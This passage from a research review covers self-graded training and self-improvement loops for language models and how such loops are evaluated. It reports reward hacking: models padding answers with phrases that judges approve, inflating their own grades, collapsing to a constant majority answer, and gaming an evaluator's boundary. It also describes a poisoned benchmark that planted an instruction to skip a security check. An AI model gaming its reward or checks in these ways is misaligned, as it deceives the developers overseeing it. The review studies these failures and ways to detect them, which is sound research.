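An output like this can come to dominate even if it is extremely rare at first. Suppose one output in a million is a string of yeses that the judge always approves, and the judge approves half of everything else. Each round of selection doubles the odds of the string, so after 20 rounds it makes up about half of all outputs. A loop that samples only a few thousand outputs per round might never produce the string by chance, but training can also reach it gradually if, for example, answers with slightly more yeses score slightly better.

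*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* trained an open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on its own grades. The model wrote solutions to GSM8K problems and was then asked "Is the answer correct?" Its reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Over six runs, its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost exactly as it did when it was rewarded for matching the known answers. Some of that rise may come from learning to put the final answer in a box, as the marking program required.

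Accuracy collapsed after much longer training. By then, the solutions had become formulaic. They repeated the final answer many times or contained the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The researchers attribute this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with any claim in a text.

Another run added judges, making the reward the average verdict of four models from different developers, including the generator itself. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed because the generator found phrases that most of the judges approved.

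Showing the judge the true answer to some of the problems did help. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge saw answers for 10% of the prompts, and slipped only slightly at 1%. The logarithm may partly explain why so few were enough. Suppose an empty phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99% on ordinary prompts, which adds 0.095 to the reward. Suppose also that when the judge can see the true answer, it gives "Yes" a probability of 99% for a right solution and 1% for a wrong one, a difference of 4.6 in reward. One such prompt then counts as much as 48 ordinary ones. The known answers would easily outweigh the phrase at 10% of prompts and offset about half of its advantage at 1%.

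Cheating is even easier for a model if training can change the grade directly. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) studied two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, that graded their own work on three tasks. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement instead of doing the task. When the grades determined the reward, the models gave themselves higher grades without becoming more accurate, especially on summaries, where a good answer is hardest to define. When the grades no longer affected the reward, most of the inflation disappeared, although some overconfidence remained.

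### Rewarding the majority answer

A model can also grade its answers by comparing them with one another. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times. Each answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise. This reward is reasonable at first, because answers that a model reaches repeatedly by different routes are more likely to be right.

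The method reinforces the model's most common answer to each problem. If the model gets a problem right 60% of the time, training pushes that rate towards 100%. But if it is right 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time, training pushes the rate of right answers towards zero. If training on one problem didn't affect the others, accuracy could rise no higher than the share of problems on which the right answer is already the most common. Training can exceed that limit only if what the model learns on some problems changes its most common answer on others.

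Self-graded training worked well at first. Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on three sets of problems and tested it on different ones, from the AIME and AMC mathematics competitions. Accuracy peaked at about double its starting level. On two of the training sets, peak accuracy matched that of reinforcement learning with an answer key. On the third and hardest, a set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it reached about 75% of the final performance with the key.

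On DAPO, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. At the same time, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. This maximized the reward because identical answers always agree with the majority. The model trained on MATH problems also collapsed when training went on for longer.

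Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping at the peak, which a developer can find with a small set of problems with known answers. The sudden rise in reward could also be a warning, but it would be ambiguous on its own, because a model learning to solve the problems would also agree with itself more often.

### Checks behind the loops that lasted

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), concludes that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. The self-grading loops that have kept working usually had such evidence somewhere, even if the reward didn't come from it.

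Simonds and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 (7 × 3 − 2). A frozen copy of the same model judged the answers. The team tried four prompts for the judge, and the model being trained learned to exploit three of them. With the most explicit prompt, it improved by about 20%, as much as it did when a program checked the arithmetic.

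The successful run's reward did not use that program, but the team needed it to find out which prompt had worked, because the judge's rewards rose under all four. The judge also read only the final answer, so the generator couldn't add arguments for that answer, as happened in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*.

The same team then let the model generate its own practice problems in integral calculus. The model reached 43% on the qualifying exam for the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a gain of 8%, and then levelled off. Simonds and colleagues suspect that the frozen judge limited further improvement. The exam has only 20 problems, so the model's one-point lead over GPT-4o (42%) means little.

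A judge doesn't have to be better at a task than the model it trains. When GPT-4o judged a stronger version of Qwen, Qwen's score rose from 50% to 67% and was still climbing when the team stopped to save money. GPT-4o was also harder to fool than the smaller judge. The team points out that it is an open question whether models will improve faster at detecting exploits than at finding them.

Developers of leading models have also combined self-grading with outside evidence. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) ranked its own responses to open-ended requests against written rubrics, and the company kept updating the judge with results from tasks with checkable answers. For DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), which writes proofs in ordinary prose, DeepSeek trained a verifier on human experts' scores of proofs, then used it to reward the model that wrote the proofs. In both cases, a model first learned from outside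 checks, then graded outputs because running such checks on every one was impractical.

Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, used no judge. Their model, also based on Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote programs to free up disk space in a simulated computer network. Only programs that freed space entered the next training set. In separate test runs, the average space gained rose from 5.2 gigabytes to 18.1 after one round of training and 25.6 after twelve. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement came in the first round, and several later versions did no better than the ones before them.

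Dodgson and colleagues claim that this design makes it impossible to optimise a proxy, but that is true only if freed space is the real goal. Deleting important files frees space just as deleting rubbish does, and some runs ended because the model had damaged the simulated network so badly that it became unusable. Measuring an outcome prevents a model from scoring well with output that merely looks good, but the measure can still leave out most of what people care about.

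### How much of the improvement is real?

Some reported self-improvement may be measurement error. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an untrained model, Alibaba's open Qwen3-8B, through the same tests as trained ones to see how much it would appear to improve. They call this apparent improvement the null.

When the untrained model answered 200 mathematics problems twice, choosing the most likely word at each step, six answers went from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong, which could be mistaken for learning and forgetting. This method should give identical answers every time, but they can change depending on which other requests the computer is processing. Sending the requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

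A popular test for new abilities also failed to distinguish the gains of self-trained models from chance. It counts problems that a model never solved in, say, 128 attempts before training but solved at least once afterwards. On a second run, the untrained model gained 7 of the 25 competition problems it had previously missed, each through a single lucky answer. Over 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, it gained an average of 17.6% of the missed problems. Self-trained models gained between 16.7% and 36.4%, within the range that the untrained model produced by chance.

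Requiring two correct answers reduced the rate to zero in the original comparison, but the rate over all 110 comparisons was still 5.8%, higher than the 4.8% measured for one of the self-trained models.

Xu and colleagues replaced the test with a stricter one. They pooled 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem, and checked statistically whether each trained model had a higher success rate. This test found no improvement in any of 11 trials on the untrained model. They then compared several ways of training on about 250 selected solutions in each of three rounds, using 60 AIME problems as the test. Where the table gives three figures, they come from three separate runs:

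| Training data | Change in accuracy, in points | Problems improved, out of the 22 hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Own solutions that matched the majority answer | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Own solutions that matched the answer key | +1.8 | 2 |
| Correct solutions from a stronger model | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |

Some of the improvement from self-training was real. In the best majority-vote run, 19 of the 60 problems improved by more than chance would explain, compared with four in each of the other two runs. The untrained model had already solved 17 of those 19 more than five times in 1,408 attempts. The other two were among the hardest problems, which it had solved five times or fewer. This fits the sharpening theory of Huang and colleagues, in which self-training makes a model's occasional successes more frequent.

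Training with the answer key, a perfect external check on the final answer, gained less than two points in the one run that used it. The stronger model's solutions had to pass the same check, so the large difference came from the solutions themselves. A check can stop a loop from learning errors, but it can't supply a method that the generator never uses.

The study used one model, light fine-tuning and only three rounds, so it doesn't show that self-training can never teach a model something new. The untrained model had failed ten of the hardest problems on every attempt, and on those even the stronger model's advantage was too small to be statistically significant.

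Looking only at average accuracy would also miss losses. On a separate set of 1,163 problems near the limit of the model's ability, training with the answer key raised accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model could no longer reliably solve 106 problems it had solved before. When trained with the majority vote instead, it lost 88. For comparison, the untrained model typically appeared to lose about eight.

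Xu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with the majority vote as the reward. On the competition problems, all three runs ended with the model repeating itself endlessly, after one, two or three rounds. Just before the end of the run that collapsed after two rounds, the majority answer's accuracy on the training problems rose from 77.9% to 85.1% and the model's answers agreed with one another more often, so a developer who watched only the vote would have concluded that training was going well. Over the same period, the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

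## Correcting the evaluator while the system improves

An evaluator learns from human ratings of the generator's earlier outputs. As training changes the generator, the evaluator has to score outputs unlike those examples. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of training from human feedback, explains why high scores become unreliable first. The original generator's outputs mostly deserve low scores, so the evaluator has few examples of the better answers that a trained generator writes.

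### Fresh ratings of current outputs

The obvious remedy is to have people compare new answers from the current generator. The developer adds these comparisons to the old ones, retrains the reward model and trains the generator against it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers expected current outputs to supply the high-quality examples missing from the earlier data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistant to one trained only on the original comparisons. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the Anthropic team typically repeated this process weekly. Meta began Llama 2's training with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training data throughout.

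The earlier example of repeated selection shows how fresh ratings can help. Its judge accepted 80% of right answers and 90% of persuasive errors. A sample of 500 answers would contain 100 persuasive errors before training and about 190 after two rounds, so the later sample provides nearly twice as many examples of these errors for retraining the judge. If retraining on that sample cuts the judge's acceptance of persuasive errors to 40%, the third round raises accuracy from 61% to 76% instead of lowering it to 58%.

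*RLHF Deciphered* calls the process effective but expensive and slow. Fresh ratings also repeat any mistake that the raters make, such as rewarding flattery. A better evaluator may not undo what the system has already learned. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a poisoned benchmark led a self-modifying agent to adopt an instruction to skip a web security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code, even after more rounds on a clean benchmark.

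### Which outputs should people rate?

Developers can get by with fewer human ratings by asking about the most informative pairs of answers. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) added 100 small networks to a reward model, each with different random starting weights. For each prompt, a generator with 9 billion parameters wrote 16 answers. The networks predicted which answer in each pair a person would choose, and the program requested a person's choice on the pair where the predictions varied most. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

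The team updated both the reward model and the generator after every 64 choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the generator did as well as one trained by the standard method on 200,000 choices between the original model's outputs. Some of the improvement came from using current outputs, because a version that picked pairs at random also did much better than the standard method. A large reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro stood in for people in making the choices, and it also graded the results. The experiment therefore can't show whether the generator learned to exploit errors in that model.

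Researchers also disagree about which pairs are most informative. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one choice gives about the difference between two scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first output. This is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 for a pair with a 90% favourite. But the method of Asghari and colleagues selects pairs on which the predictions of its 100 networks vary, so it passes over a pair if every network predicts 50%.

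*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested another selection rule on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The rule picks prompts on which the generator is uncertain, then the two answers whose implicit rewards differ most. It barely improved on random choice and made each cycle about 20 times longer, though it seemed to prevent some collapses in the weakest model. By contrast, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that its selection methods produced much stronger reward models than fixed rules did. The savings evidently depend on the selection rule, and random choice among current outputs is a strong alternative.

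### Training the judge along with the generator

Early self-rewarding models learned to give better answers, but their training did not directly target their judgement. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added training for judgement. The model writes answers, judges each one several times, and then compares those judgements to decide which are better. It trains on both the preferred answers and the preferred judgements. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark graded by GPT-4, the win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct rose from 22.9% to 39.4%.

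The gain may be slightly inflated. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) points out that the team compared settings for controlling answer length on the same benchmark it used to report results. The model was also the only evaluator of its own judgements, so an error it always made would go unnoticed.

Later work has continued to train judges on their own output. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) used self-training to build a reward model that reasons before it scores, and it outperformed several strong alternatives. However, training one model to generate and judge can harm both skills. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes an experiment in which both tasks shared added weights amounting to less than 1% of the model. After five rounds, the model's KL divergence from the original was 34 times that of a comparison run.

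The model solved more of its training problems but did worse on HumanEval, a separate programming test. Its training outputs shrank from 185 tokens to 86, perhaps because the added tasks called for shorter text. It also became worse than the original model at correcting code after reflecting on it. Three settings for limiting the drift failed to prevent it.

Separate weights would avoid this interference, but a judge and a generator that learn from each other can still drift together. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play study in which the share of a model's outputs approved by its own judge rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy against hidden answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors.

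Preventing joint drift requires some standard that doesn't move with the models. Known answers did this for self-graded mathematics, and expert texts did it for fitted writing rubrics. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes four safeguards:

- Every update to the judge includes some fixed reference data.
- The program blocks updates that move the judge too far from that data.
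- The generator learns more slowly than the judge, so the judge can settle first.
- The judge freezes once it has used up a set allowance of drift.

The last safeguard brings back the original problem, because the generator keeps training against a frozen evaluator. The reference data is also most informative about outputs that resemble it.

Another system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, replaces an evaluator only after checking the new one against fixed answers or human labels. But the panels that grade its outputs include the system's own evaluator. Chen and colleagues report that without that evaluator on the panel, the system's theorem prover lost its apparent lead over one designed by people, scoring 4.03 against 4.08.

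### Searching for mistakes before the generator finds them

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, introduced REFORM, a method that uses a reward model's own scores to find responses it misjudges:

1. Select the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model agrees most confidently with the human choice. Earlier work found that such pairs have a strong influence on training.
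2. Have a model trained on the human preferences write a new good response to each prompt. At each step, choose from its likely next tokens one that gives a low reward, while keeping the text fluent.
3. Have a model trained on reversed preferences write a new bad response, this time choosing tokens that give a high reward.
4. Keep a good response if it scores below the original bad one, and a bad response if it scores above the original good one.
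5. Add these cases to the training data with the correct order, and retrain the reward model.

The main experiments used 42,537 safety comparisons from Anthropic and about 74,000 from the BeaverTails dataset. REFORM enlarged each set by about a tenth. To test robustness, the researchers padded the test responses, or repeated, misspelled or capitalised harmful words, and measured how far the reward model's accuracy fell. The conference version by Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) reports that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average, although capitalisation reduced accuracy slightly more than before.

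The reward model's accuracy on unaltered responses fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Anthropic data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. Each test set had 512 pairs, so drops of this size could be due to chance. Generators trained against the repaired reward model produced somewhat less harmful text, as judged by Gemini.

No person checks the pairs that REFORM adds to the training data. REFORM treats a response as good because a model trained to write good responses produced it, so that model's mistakes can enter the data as corrections. Pathmanathan and Huang tested the labels with GPT-4 and Gemini, but they recommend human ratings where a developer can afford them. They also acknowledge that no search can find every failure. Their experiments made one repair to a fixed reward model, whereas a self-improvement loop would need repeated repairs as its generator changed.

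### Caution and early stopping

A developer can also distrust scores on which several reward models disagree:

cautious score = average score − k · standard deviation of the scores

Suppose five reward models score one caption at 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and another at 0.5, 1.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 5.0. The second caption has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.0. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average (k = 1) gives cautious scores of 1.9 for the first caption and 0.9 for the second, so training favours the first.

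Penalizing disagreement among reward models can't catch an error they all share, and it also lowers the scores of good outputs that are merely unusual. Disagreement can also be used to choose which outputs people rate, as in the method of Asghari and colleagues. The two uses can be combined, so that training avoids an output the models disagree on until a person has rated it. There is limited evidence that penalties help in practice, and the small reduction in reward hacking that Abahana measured could have been due to chance.

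Stopping early is simpler. The developer saves versions of the generator during training and keeps the one that does best on a second measure, which should be separate from the training score. When Oh and colleagues trained generators against a weak reward model, some won over 90% of comparisons judged by that model while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* cites a similar problem in self-improving coding agents. In 73.8% of runs that optimised code for graphics processors, the reward rose without a matching gain on held-out tests.

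A single additional measure may not be enough. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports that self-training first improved a model's code, then made it worse on the same measure the training targeted. The paper also reports cases where the target score kept rising while other abilities declined. It proposes a gate that rejects a training strategy if it damages protected abilities.

Stopping early also gives up whatever later training could have added. Earlier methods that updated the reward model continually tended to collapse, and Asghari and colleagues found that going back to a saved version gave worse results than preventing the collapse. They kept training stable by adding a small positive constant to the training signal, which is an answer's predicted chance of winning minus one half.

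### How a held-out set wears out

A second measure loses its value if a developer keeps using it to make decisions. Suppose a loop tests every new version on the same 400 yes-or-no questions, with answers supplied by people, and accepts any version that beats the current one. Suppose the original and all 99 proposed versions have a true accuracy of 50%. Chance alone moves each score by about 2.5 points.

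The second version tested has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the first, the third has a 1 in 3 chance of being the best so far, and so on. The expected number of acceptances is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The best of the 100 scores will be about 56%. The developer will have recorded four improvements and a gain of six points, but the system has not improved. Chen and colleagues analyse this case on the assumption that the versions' errors are independent. Real versions often make the same mistakes, which reduces the false gain.

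The false gain can be larger if new proposals use earlier results. Suppose a program fills in 100 true-or-false answer sheets at random and receives only whether each one scores above half. It reverses every answer on the sheets that score below half, which raises the average score to 52%. A majority vote of the 100 sheets then scores about 65% on these questions, but would still score 50% on new questions on the same subject.

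The same thing can happen to human ratings used to check a judge. If a developer repeatedly revises the judge's instructions and keeps the version that agrees best with the same ratings, the instructions start to fit those particular raters and items. The ratings also cover old outputs, so they become less relevant as the generator changes.

New ratings for every decision would solve both problems but cost the most. Researchers in adaptive data analysis, the study of data that people reuse after seeing earlier results, have found cheaper protections. Dwork and colleagues introduced the reusable holdout in 2015, using ideas from differential privacy, which adds random noise so that an answer reveals little about any one item. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, from the same year, releases a new score only when that score clearly beats the best so far. It would release no new score for nearly all of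 the random answer sheets, and so would reveal very little.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a version that tells an AI research agent only whether its latest model is the best so far. If the jth improvement comes within T attempts, the feedback up to that point can take at most N different forms, where N is the number of ways to place j − 1 later improvements among T − 1 attempts. The margin of error has to allow for all of them:

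margin = √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

Here n is the number of test items and δ is the accepted risk of error at that improvement. With 5,000 items, 50 attempts and a total risk of 5% spread over seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

The agents worked on eight tasks, one of which was to train a reward model on human comparisons. They did at least as well with this minimal feedback as with full scores, and even with full scores they showed no sign of overfitting. The researchers suggest that this is because successful strategies are simple. A fresh agent given a description of at most 32 tokens and no access to the validation data matched the original result in 38 of 41 cases.

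The agents did overfit when the team gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. A fresh agent couldn't reproduce these gains from a short description. Using this failure as a test for overfitting caught all 38 cases and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. Reusing a benchmark may therefore do little harm in ordinary research, but an agent should not be able to read the test items.

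### A guarantee for repeated decisions

Developers who want a guarantee can require stronger evidence as the loop continues. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called REUSE, which reveals to the system only which proposal was accepted, if any. For each proposal, REUSE counts the test items on which exactly one of the new and current versions succeeds, then checks whether the new version succeeds on more of these than chance would explain. It divides a fixed risk of error, such as 5%, among every comparison that could arise under any history of decisions. If the test items are a fair sample and nothing else about them leaks to the system, there is a 95% probability that all the accepted changes are real improvements.

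The required evidence grows quickly. Suppose each round has eight proposals, the total risk is 5%, and the method allots half of each comparison's share of that risk to this test. If two versions differ on 100 items, a proposal must win 67 of them in the first round and 89 in round 100, after three acceptances. Late in a run, small but real improvements will often fail the test.

In the experiment, a language model spent 200 rounds proposing changes to a program that classified forest types. The table shows results over 30 runs with 2,000 test items, using a larger untouched set to measure real improvement:

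| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted changes per run | False improvements in all runs | Real gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the proposal with the highest score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.0 points |
| Divide the risk equally among all tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.4 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.0 points |

Nearly a fifth of the changes the simplest rule accepted were not improvements, yet its final programs were as good as REUSE's. REUSE's main benefit on this task was a more accurate record of progress. The simplest rule overstated its final gain by about 0.4 points, while REUSE showed no clear overstatement. Because the task had known answers, the experiment doesn't show how REUSE would work with learned judges.

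Corrections of this kind don't remove bias in the verdicts themselves. Suppose training causes a judge to overrate the outputs by 5 more points on average, and the grader used for the final check shares 60% of that increase. The measured gain will be 3 points too high, no matter how many new questions the developer adds.

### The evidence behind claims of recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement usually means more than a rising score. The system should also become better at making further improvements. Chen and colleagues audited the evidence for such claims in October 2026. They searched for papers that used the phrase or a close variant and found 114 studies that had run and evaluated an improvement loop, 90 of which described their own system as recursively self-improving. Among those 90:

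- 81 (90%) reported some evaluation beyond the tasks that guided development, but only 54 (60%) clearly used tasks that had played no part in selection.
- 20 (22%) ran the whole loop at least twice and evaluated the results independently of development.
- 26 claimed that the procedure for making improvements had itself improved, but only 4 of them compared an earlier and a later procedure from identical starting points with equal budgets.

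Improvement procedures should be compared from the same starting point, because a later procedure may otherwise work on a system that is easier to improve. MetaRSI met this standard by giving its original and updated procedures copies of the same system. The updated procedure added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. AIDE² compared an improvement procedure that its system had discovered with one designed by people. They finished at 0.780 and 0.782, a result its researchers called inconclusive.

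The audit probably makes the field look better than it is. A language model did much of the coding, and where it disagreed with an independent human coder, a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases. In a random sample where disagreements were resolved this way, only 45% of the 22 self-described recursive studies clearly used tasks that played no part in selection, and 14% evaluated repeated runs. These percentages are rough because the sample is small. The audit also missed work on self-improvement that doesn't use its search phrase.

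In 24 of the 114 studies, the researchers reported that gains made during development carried over only partly, or not at all, to an independent check. A robotics system accepted a series of changes that passed its tests, but in 123 rounds it never completed its target task. It had learned to stop exactly on the boundary that its evaluator counted as reaching the target.

Most of the 90 studies were in areas such as programming, where a computer can check the result. In 14 studies, the system changed its own evaluator, scoring criteria or tests, and 8 of those reported no fixed outside reference to control the changes. Of the 25 studies with at least some open-ended outputs, one relied on human raters alone for its final evaluation, four relied on a model judge alone, and five reported no evaluation beyond the development tasks. The other 15 combined different kinds of grader, sometimes including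 the system's own evaluator.
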